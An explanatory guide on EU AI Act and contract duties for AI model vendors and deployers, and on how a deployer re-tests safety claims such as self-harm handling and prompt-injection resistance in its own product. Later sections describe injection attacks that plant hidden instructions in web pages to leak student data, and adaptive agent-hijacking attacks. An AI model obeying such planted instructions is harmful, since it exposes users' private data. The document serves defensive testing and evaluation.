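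Suppose a software firm uses Claude's API to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. Anthropic is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the AI system, and the supermarket is the deployer. If the supermarket built the tool for its own recruiters, it would be both provider and deployer, because Article 3 also covers systems a company puts into service for its own use. A company that builds a product on an API is therefore usually a provider. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of the system and the provider of the model can be different companies, each with its own obligations.

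Fine-tuning rarely makes a customer the provider of the model as well. The European Commission explains in an FAQ that this happens only if the customer significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rule of thumb, the customer would have to use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, and few customers come close to that. If the customer cannot find or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

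### What a vendor must disclose

Under *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep two sets of documents. One covers the testing process and evaluation results and goes to the authorities on request. The other is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

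*Annex XII* sets out the minimum content of the second set:

- the model's intended tasks, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- the technical means needed to integrate it
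- information about the data used for training, testing and validation

The list does not include safety scores, the prompt and filters used to produce them, or the safeguards that run on each access route. A vendor could supply every item on the list, and the software firm still could not tell whether a child safety score depended on a chat prompt.

However, the list is only a minimum. The software firm could argue that to understand a model's limitations, it must know that the model's safety scores fall sharply without the vendor's prompt. That argument seems strong where the vendor has measured the drop, as Anthropic has. The vendor might answer that the information is a trade secret, which Article 53 protects, or that Recital 101 calls only for "proportionate" transparency. Even if the vendor has to disclose what it knows, that duty would not require it to test the customer's product.

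Vendors of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that self-hosts a smaller open model may therefore get less information from its vendor than an API customer does, even though it has more to rebuild.

A company that thinks a vendor has withheld required information can complain to the European Commission, which published a form for this in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint. It may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

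A model's release date does not always show whether these duties already apply. Vendors have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2, 2025. The European Commission treats all versions that one company derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, so a version released in 2026 could still be within the grace period. Customers may be unable to tell, because vendors don't always publish how versions are related.

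### High-risk uses

The duty to test is clearest for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include some safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for certain listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Ranking job applicants is one of the listed uses.

Before selling its recruitment tool, the software firm will have to show that the finished system meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card could be part of the evidence, but it describes only one component of that system. The law here is closer to the configuration view than to the model view.

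*Article 25* also requires the firm to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, explicitly added models to the supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines.

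A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. Under Article 25, this happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- modifies the system substantially
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

Companies are most likely to do the last of these by accident. If the supermarket bought a general office assistant and recruiters there began using it to rank applicants, the supermarket could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's testing duties.

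In that case, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This is close to what a deployer needs to check a system card's assumptions. But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor may be able to do this with a sentence in its usage policy. The exception covers only changes to an existing AI system, so on a plain reading it would not exempt Anthropic from making a written agreement with the software firm.

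The Act does not specify what information suppliers must share under these agreements. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk products. A firm that rents a model through a cloud platform has a contract with the platform but possibly none with the model's vendor, which knows how the tests were set up. An agent may also call a website whose owner does not know the site has become part of a high-risk system.

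Schnurr notes that agents working together can behave in ways that none of their models does alone, so someone has to assess the whole system. This supports testing by the company that assembles it. Schnurr also wants to keep the duties for high-risk systems from becoming general requirements for every supplier. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support the series in which the paper appears. They have a commercial interest in whether those duties are extended, but they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

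The supermarket, as a deployer in the legal sense, has lighter duties. Under *Article 26*, it must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign competent people to oversee it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- stop using the system and notify the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk
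- report serious incidents immediately
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

The supermarket does not have to repeat the provider's safety tests. The instructions for use therefore work much like a list of assumptions of use. If they cover only applications in English, the supermarket cannot rely on the provider's assessment for applications in Polish.

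### When the EU rules apply

The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Older guidance, including some of the Commission's own, still gives August 2026 as the start date.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Article 53, for general-purpose models new to the market |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for those models |
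| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems without adequate safeguards against certain sexual material |
| August 2, 2027 | Article 53, for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 25 and 26, for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 25 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Until December 2027, the software firm cannot use Article 25 to demand test access from Anthropic. Even after that, the Digital Omnibus generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the deadline, unless their design later changes significantly. If the firm launches its tool before the deadline, a later switch to a new model may therefore bring the tool under the full rules, though the Act does not specify whether a change of model always counts as significant.

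A ban that applies from December 2, 2026 makes some companies responsible for safeguards in their own products. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against such output, and the output is reasonably foreseeable and can be reproduced without significant technical changes.

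The Digital Omnibus lists refusal training, safe prompt design, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and the safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. If two companies build photo apps on the same open-weight image model and only one adds a filter, the other may be breaking the law, even if the model's card reports good results with a filter the vendor used in its own app. Companies that merely use such a system break the ban only if they use it to produce the forbidden material.

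### What vendors have to publish

The EU's Code of Practice gives vendors a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its Transparency chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers the same two sets of documents as Article 53. Vendors that sign it also agree to answer customers' requests for further information about a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A deployer could use such a request to ask which prompt and filters were used to obtain a particular score.

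A separate chapter on safety and security applies to vendors of the most advanced models. The European Commission points out that this chapter has them consider how their models might act as agents. That brings their tests closer to real products, but the chapter does not require them to test each customer's agent.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report, which can be part of a system card, on its intended uses, any restrictions on use and their catastrophic risk assessments in summary. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk involves harm such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, far more than a patient chat would cause by handling self-harm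 badly.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, so a deployer cannot use the law to recover its own losses. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires a vendor to show that the results in its system card hold in a customer's product.

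### What the contract adds

Without a statutory right to test results or access, a deployer depends on its contract. In their standard 2025 business terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied their services "as is" and limited most claims to about what the customer had paid over the previous year. Both also made customers responsible for checking whether the model's outputs suited their use. A small company that pays $5,000 a year for API access could therefore recover only about that amount on most claims after a serious failure, even if it won its case.

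Usage policies impose further duties on the customer. In 2024, according to the Center for American Progress, all the major vendors required customers to tell users when they were talking to an AI, but outsiders could not see how vendors enforced this. In June 2024, Anthropic began allowing products for minors on its API if the customer added certain safety features and told users that the product relied on AI. A school that ran its homework helper without those features would breach its contract and be in a weak position to blame the vendor for a harmful reply.

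OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers send an anonymised identifier for each user, so that it can trace abuse to one person without disrupting the whole company's access.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. The most useful terms cover facts only the vendor can know, such as which classifiers run on the customer's account and route, and require notice before those classifiers change. A deployer should also get written permission for adversarial testing, because a few thousand harmful prompts sent to test a product can look like misuse.

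### Whether a system card is a warranty

A warranty is a contractual promise that a product has a stated quality. Most system-card results don't fit this definition well because they report what happened in a past test. If Opus 5, run without a system prompt, gave harmless answers to 96.34% of Anthropic's test requests, that remains true however badly the model performs in a hospital's product. The hospital would have to show that Anthropic promised the same result in that product, and the terms of sale and the card's own exclusions would make this difficult.

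The hospital would have a better argument that it relied on a false statement if the card misdescribed the vendor's current safeguards, although the limits on liability could still apply. For example, the card might state that a classifier checks all API traffic when the classifier is not running on the hospital's account. Anthropic made a mistake of this kind when it left its biological classifiers off some contractors' traffic for almost a year.

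A deployer takes a greater legal risk when it repeats the vendor's figures to its own customers. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that its underlying model worked well only on academic writing. A company that advertises its patient chat with a score Anthropic measured on claude.ai could be making a similar mistake.

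A deployer's marketing can also change its duties in the EU. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's sales materials and public statements. If a firm advertises a general writing assistant for ranking job applicants, the assistant may become a high-risk system.

Courts have started to consider who pays when a chatbot causes harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025, a US federal court in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. It also let her proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case left open how far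 a model's supplier is liable for another company's product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A vendor and a deployer can agree on who will bear the cost, but their contract cannot take away an injured person's right to claim. The directive protects individuals, so a deployer that loses money because it trusted a system card still has to rely on its contract.

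## How to re-test a model in another configuration

A contract may repay some of the damage after a failure, but a deployer can find many failures before launch by testing its own configuration. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record the configuration.
2. List each safety claim the product relies on, the configuration the vendor tested and the layer the claim depends on.
3. Mark that layer as present, changed or missing in the new product.
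4. Reproduce a published figure in a set-up like the vendor's, to check the test itself.
5. Change one layer at a time, then test the finished product.
6. Let someone attack the product who can change tactics along the way.
7. Compare the results with thresholds set in advance, and list the events that will force a new test.

In this invented example, a university builds a support service for its students on Claude Opus 5, which it calls through a cloud platform's API. The service has the university's own system prompt. It can search the student handbook and welfare pages (retrieval), look up a student's record, and use a browser tool to open outside pages such as housing adverts. Most students ask about fees and deadlines, but some write late at night because they are in distress. All the service's test results are also invented, but the figures from Anthropic and other named sources are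 real.

### Recording the configuration

The record should be exact enough for a colleague to rebuild the service. The university writes down:

- the model's full version name and the access route
- the effort, thinking and length settings
- the complete system prompt
- the documents the service searches, their date, and how many passages it adds to each request
- the description and permissions of every tool
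- the platform's filters and their thresholds, and any fallback model
- who reads the logs, and how often

A complete record of the test configuration includes the values of default settings, because defaults can change between models. Anthropic set the default effort to high for Opus 5 and to medium for Opus 5.5, so a record that gives the effort only as "default" could mean either.

### Which claims need a new test

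The university then makes a table of the claims it had planned to rely on. These are four of the entries:

| Claim from the Opus 5 card | Configuration tested | Layer it depends on | State of that layer in the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate behaviour in 90% of self-harm conversations | claude.ai prompt, thinking on, production filters off | System prompt | Changed |
| No successful injection in 129 browser scenarios | Cowork harness, auto mode on | Probes and action classifier | Missing, and the harness has changed |
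| Harmless answers to 96.34% of single harmful requests | API, no system prompt, seven languages | Weights | Present |
| Very few successful attacks on the cyber safeguards | Earlier snapshot, classifiers on | Vendor-side classifier | Unknown |

The university treats a layer it is unsure about as missing until the platform confirms that it runs. It also checks the conditions attached to each safeguard. For example, Anthropic runs extra classifiers that look for injections in screenshots, but describes them only for its own computer use tool. The university's own browser tool probably doesn't get them.

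A layer marked "present" still needs a short check, because the new prompt and the retrieved documents can affect the model's output. The changed and missing layers need full tests, starting where a failure would do the most harm. For the university, that means testing the self-harm and injection claims first.

Before testing, the university decides what will count as a pass. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends this order because it stops people from moving the goalposts once they have seen the results. IMDA separates hard gates, where the test must show no failures at all, from comparative thresholds, such as doing at least as well as the base model or the previous version. It puts self-harm among the hard gates. The university sets three thresholds:

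- No conversation may give details of a method of suicide or self-harm.
- The share of appropriate conversations may be at most 10 percentage points lower than with Anthropic's published chat prompt.
- No attack may send a student's data outside the service.

### Checking the test itself

A low score can come from a faulty test as well as from an unsafe product, so the university first tries to reproduce one of Anthropic's results. Anthropic ran BBQ, a public bias test, without a system prompt and with thinking off. Opus 5 correctly answered 81.6% of the questions whose passage contained the answer. If the university runs 1,000 of those questions in the same way, its score should differ from that figure by no more than about 2.4 points through chance. A score of 70% would suggest that its software is calling the wrong version of the model, using the wrong setting or misreading the answers.

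A small mismatch between the re-test and the system card can come from a difference in test format rather than in the model's safety. Gringras found that a model scoring 90% on a bias benchmark can score 99% on the same questions without the answer options.

The university can't run Anthropic's self-harm conversations because they are private, but it can copy the method. Another model plays a scripted user, and a grader judges the whole conversation. The university's counsellors write or edit 400 scripts and set half aside. They run the other 200 on Opus 5 twice, once without a system prompt and once with Anthropic's published chat prompt.

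Anthropic's scores for these two set-ups were 69% and 90%. The university's scores don't have to match, because its scripts are different, but they should show a gap in the same direction. If the bare model scored 98%, the scripts would probably be too easy or the grader too lenient. The university's example scores are 71% and 90%, so the test can evidently detect the kind of difference the university is looking for.

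The grader also needs checking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Gringras calculated that replacing the model judge with a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

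When failures are rare, even a fairly good grader can be wrong about most of the failures it records. Suppose 2% of conversations are actually bad, and the grader catches all of them but also fails 5% of the good ones. About 7 in 10 of the recorded failures would then be good conversations. The university's counsellors therefore read every conversation that the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes.

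### How many cases to run

To compare two configurations, the number of cases needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates the tester wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the configurations have the same success rate. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

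| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each configuration |
|---|---|
| 90% and 69% | about 55 |
| 90% and 80% | about 196 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 98.5% and 96.3% | about 820 |

The first row uses Opus 5's self-harm scores with and without Anthropic's prompt, and the last uses its scores on single harmful requests, slightly rounded. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many conversations. The university wants to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, so it needs about 200 conversations for each configuration.

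The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. They share the same story and weak point, so if one run fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A common correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. Anthropic's multi-turn election test runs each of 12 scenarios ten times with different users and conversation lengths, for 120 conversations in total. If *r* were 0.2, they would give about as much information as 43 independent conversations (120 ÷ 2.8). New scripts therefore add more information than repeats, and the university runs each of its 200 scripts once.

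The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a fuller method, a generalised linear mixed model, in its report AI 800-3. This method estimates how hard each question is and how accurately the AI model would answer similar questions outside the test. A small team can get most of the benefit by counting scenarios instead of runs.

If a test finds no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true failure rate, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Anthropic's result of 0 failures in 129 browser scenarios is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

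Anthropic's attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and the bound should be 3 divided by the number of scenarios, or 2.3%. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but only by assuming that attempts in the same scenario are independent. The results without safeguards contradict that assumption. About 48 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all within 11 scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread across about 40.

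Most deployers can't run enough prompts to detect very rare failures. IMDA suggests that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that many would have only about a 63% chance of producing even one failure. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

### The conversation claim, one layer at a time

The university now adds its own layers one by one and runs the same 200 scripts each time. IMDA recommends this kind of comparison, with and without a component, because a test of the whole product can show that something is wrong but not where. These are the invented results:

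| Configuration | Appropriate conversations out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 142 (71%) |
| Anthropic's published prompt | 180 (90%) |
| University's prompt | 176 (88%) |
| University's prompt and retrieval | 158 (79%) |
| Finished service, with the browser tool | 156 (78%) |

The university's prompt does about as well as Anthropic's. Adding retrieval lowers the score by 9 points, give or take 7, which is unlikely to be chance. Testing the prompt alone would not have revealed this drop. The transcripts show why it happens. When a student writes "I can't go on", the search returns the page about withdrawing from a course, and the model replies with which form to fill in.

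The university changes the search so that any sign of distress brings up the counselling page first. It then tests the finished service on the 200 scripts it had set aside, because a good score on the scripts that exposed the fault might only show that the change works on those scripts. For comparison, it also runs the 200 scripts on Opus 5 with Anthropic's prompt. The service behaves appropriately in 176 conversations (88%), and Opus 5 with Anthropic's prompt does so in 178 (89%).

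An ordinary significance test would find no difference between these scores, but a test with too few conversations would also find none. The university therefore checks the difference against its equivalence margin. The 90% range for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.645 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The method uses a 90% range because it combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. Here the service is 1 point worse, with a range from 6 points worse to 4 points better. This fits inside the university's margin of 10 points but would not fit inside a margin of 5.

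A narrower margin requires more conversations. If both configurations really score 90%, an 80% chance of proving equivalence takes about 154 conversations in each for a margin of 10 points, 616 for 5 points and 3,850 for 2 points. A deployer who only needs to show that its version isn't much worse can check just one end of the range, which reduces the number for a 10-point margin from 154 to about 111.

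The counselling staff, not the software team, should set the margin because its size is a judgement about harm. A 10-point margin allows up to one more poor conversation in every ten. The university's counsellors accept this because most of the failures they read were mild, such as overlong replies, and the hard gate covers the worst ones.

No conversation in the final test gave details of a method. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1.5% of conversations like these still could. The university therefore decides to launch, but adds a rule outside the model that displays the duty counsellor's number and alerts a staff member when a conversation shows signs of distress. In its claim table, it replaces Anthropic's 90% with its own 88% and the date of the test.

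### The injection claim

The university can't reproduce Anthropic's result here because it doesn't have the probes and classifier behind it. It has to build replacements and measure how well they work. Anthropic published a useful example of this kind of test when it compared safeguards for browser use with Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones, so the older safeguards had made little difference.

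The university makes 60 web pages with hidden instructions to send a student's details to an outside address. It tries ten versions of the attack on each page and adds its defences one at a time. The results are again invented:

| Configuration | Scenarios in which data left, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Model and browser tool | 7 |
| Page text only in tool results, with a warning in the system prompt | 5 |
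| A small model also screens each page | 2 |
| No access to student records in any session that uses the browser | 0 |

The first result, 12% of scenarios, is close to the 8.5% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 without safeguards. The next two steps seem to help, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The last step removes the records from the agent's reach, so its effect on them doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

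With no failures in 60 scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%. However, the bound only covers attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker won't pick attacks at random. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, describes new attacks that CAISI and UK AISI developed specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team wrote the attacks using one random set of tasks and tested them on others it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best standard attack.

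The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about a product. Making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model dates from October 2024, and newer ones resist injection much better, but the lesson about fixed attacks still applies.

CAISI also advises looking at each malicious task separately, because an average gives equal weight to a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of someone's files. The university therefore scores what the attacker achieved as well as whether the model obeyed.

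The university gives a security student two days, a description of the service and permission to change the attack after each attempt. In three scenarios, she gets the agent to copy the user's last message into a web address and open it. The attack can't reach the student records, but it exposes the user's reason for asking about counselling, which breaches the university's third threshold.

The university limits the browser to exact addresses on a list that staff maintain, so the model can't add anything to an address. It chooses this over improving its screening model and trying again. In two more days of testing, the tester makes the model follow hidden instructions on nine pages, but no data leaves. Students can no longer search for housing adverts, because the adverts' addresses change daily. The university accepts that loss and launches. In its claim table, it replaces Anthropic's zero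 with the two access rules.

The record should include how long the attacker worked and what help they had. For Opus 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic reports that one outside firm completed a single task after roughly 100 hours, while another found no working jailbreak in about 16 hours. If the card had included only the shorter test, the same safeguards would have looked stronger.

### What outsiders cannot reproduce

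Some of a vendor's evidence stays out of reach however much a deployer spends:

- **Private test sets.** If Anthropic published its browser environments, for example, future models could train on them.
- **Variants without safety training.** Deployers lose little here, because findings about what the weights can do largely carry over.
- **Vendor probes.** A customer can test a product in which they run, but can't install them elsewhere.

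Public tools can fill part of the gap. UK AISI has open-sourced Inspect, a framework that handles tool use, multi-turn conversations and grading by a model, so the university could run most of its tests in it. The companion collection, Inspect Evals, includes *AgentDojo*, which hides prompt injections in simulated tools for office work, travel and similar tasks. CAISI has released an extended version of *AgentDojo* with attacks that run malicious code, steal many files at once or send personalised phishing emails. *AgentThreatBench*, also in Inspect Evals, adds poisoned memory and scores whether the agent still does useful work, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a test of security alone.

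These tests are useful for checking a set-up and catching gross faults, but they are weaker evidence that a product is safe. Anthropic says Claude models have saturated most public prompt-injection benchmarks, and the tests use simulated tools rather than the university's own. A deployer should add scenarios built from its own pages and keep them private so that later models aren't trained on them.

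For ordinary harmful content, IMDA points to AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The benchmark is available in Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how to connect an application, choose the number of prompts and get a grade from A to E. The detailed results are more useful than the grade because an average can hide a single serious failure.

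A deployer can replace a missing filter with a small screening model, as the university does for web pages, or with OpenAI's free moderation service for unsafe text. Each replacement is a new layer and needs its own row in the claim table.

The International Network's document is practical on goals, graders and cost, but it excludes red-teaming and refers readers elsewhere for agents, so it would help the university more with conversations than with its browser tool. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft NIST guide whose intended readers include deployers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft, which sets out four stages for organisations that want to design an assessment around their own aims. NIST took comments on it until October 6, 2026. CAISI's later work appears under a new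 name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### When to test again

A test result describes the configuration on the day of the test. IMDA recommends testing again after significant changes, after feedback that reveals a gap, and on a regular schedule. The university turns this into a list of events and assigns someone to watch for each one:

| Event | What the university runs again |
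|---|---|
| New model version, or a change in effort or thinking | Everything |
| Edit to the system prompt | Conversation test |
| Large change to the documents or the search | Conversation test with retrieval |
| New tool, permission or allowed address | Injection test, including a live attacker |
| Change to a platform filter or fallback model | Every claim that depends on that layer |
| New published attack, or a revised system card | The affected rows of the claim table |
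| Complaint or incident | That case, which then joins the test set |
| First day of each month | A fixed set of 50 prompts |

In its guide to Opus 5.5, Anthropic says prompts written for Opus 5 should work without changes, but it also lists four changes that can break existing software, and thinking is now always on. Thinking counts towards the limit on a reply's length, so a limit that suited Opus 5 with thinking off can cut a reply short. In the student service, the missing part could be the counsellor's phone number. Anthropic also gives advice for cases where the model follows instructions in text that a user has pasted, which matters here because students often paste emails. It tells developers to test effort levels on their own evaluations rather than carry over the old setting.

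The monthly run is meant to catch unannounced changes, such as the new classifier that Fable 5 received without a new model name. Fifty prompts will reveal only large changes, and they will also produce false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The university therefore runs the full test after an alarm and doesn't change the product until it has the result.

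### If the company is small

A company with five employees may not be able to write 400 scripts or hire someone to attack its system, and the market offers little help. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which covers a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, observes that much current testing covers models rather than finished applications.

But a company doesn't have to test everything equally well. It can rank the tests by the harm they guard against and stop when the money runs out. IMDA suggests judging severity by who could get hurt and what the product is connected to, and likelihood by how much people review its output. A small college with the same service and two days to spare might make this list:

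| Order | Harm | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dangerous reply to a suicidal student | 40 scripted conversations, all read by a counsellor |
| 2 | Hidden text sends a student's data away | A review of permissions, then 20 planted pages |
| 3 | A wrong visa or fee deadline | 50 questions with answers from the handbook |
| 4 | Needless refusals | A few dozen ordinary questions, if time allows |

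The 40 conversations and the 50 handbook questions meet IMDA's suggested minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but the 20 planted pages fall short of it. All these tests are too small to prove that a failure is rare, but they are useful for finding common ones. Even if none of the 40 conversations fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.5%. If the service mishandles one conversation in ten, 40 conversations have a 98.5% chance of including at least one failure. If it mishandles one in a hundred, the chance is 33%.

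The college can also save money by removing a risk instead of measuring it. Reviewing permissions takes an afternoon and needs no statistics. If the college can't afford to test the browser tool, it can launch the service without it.
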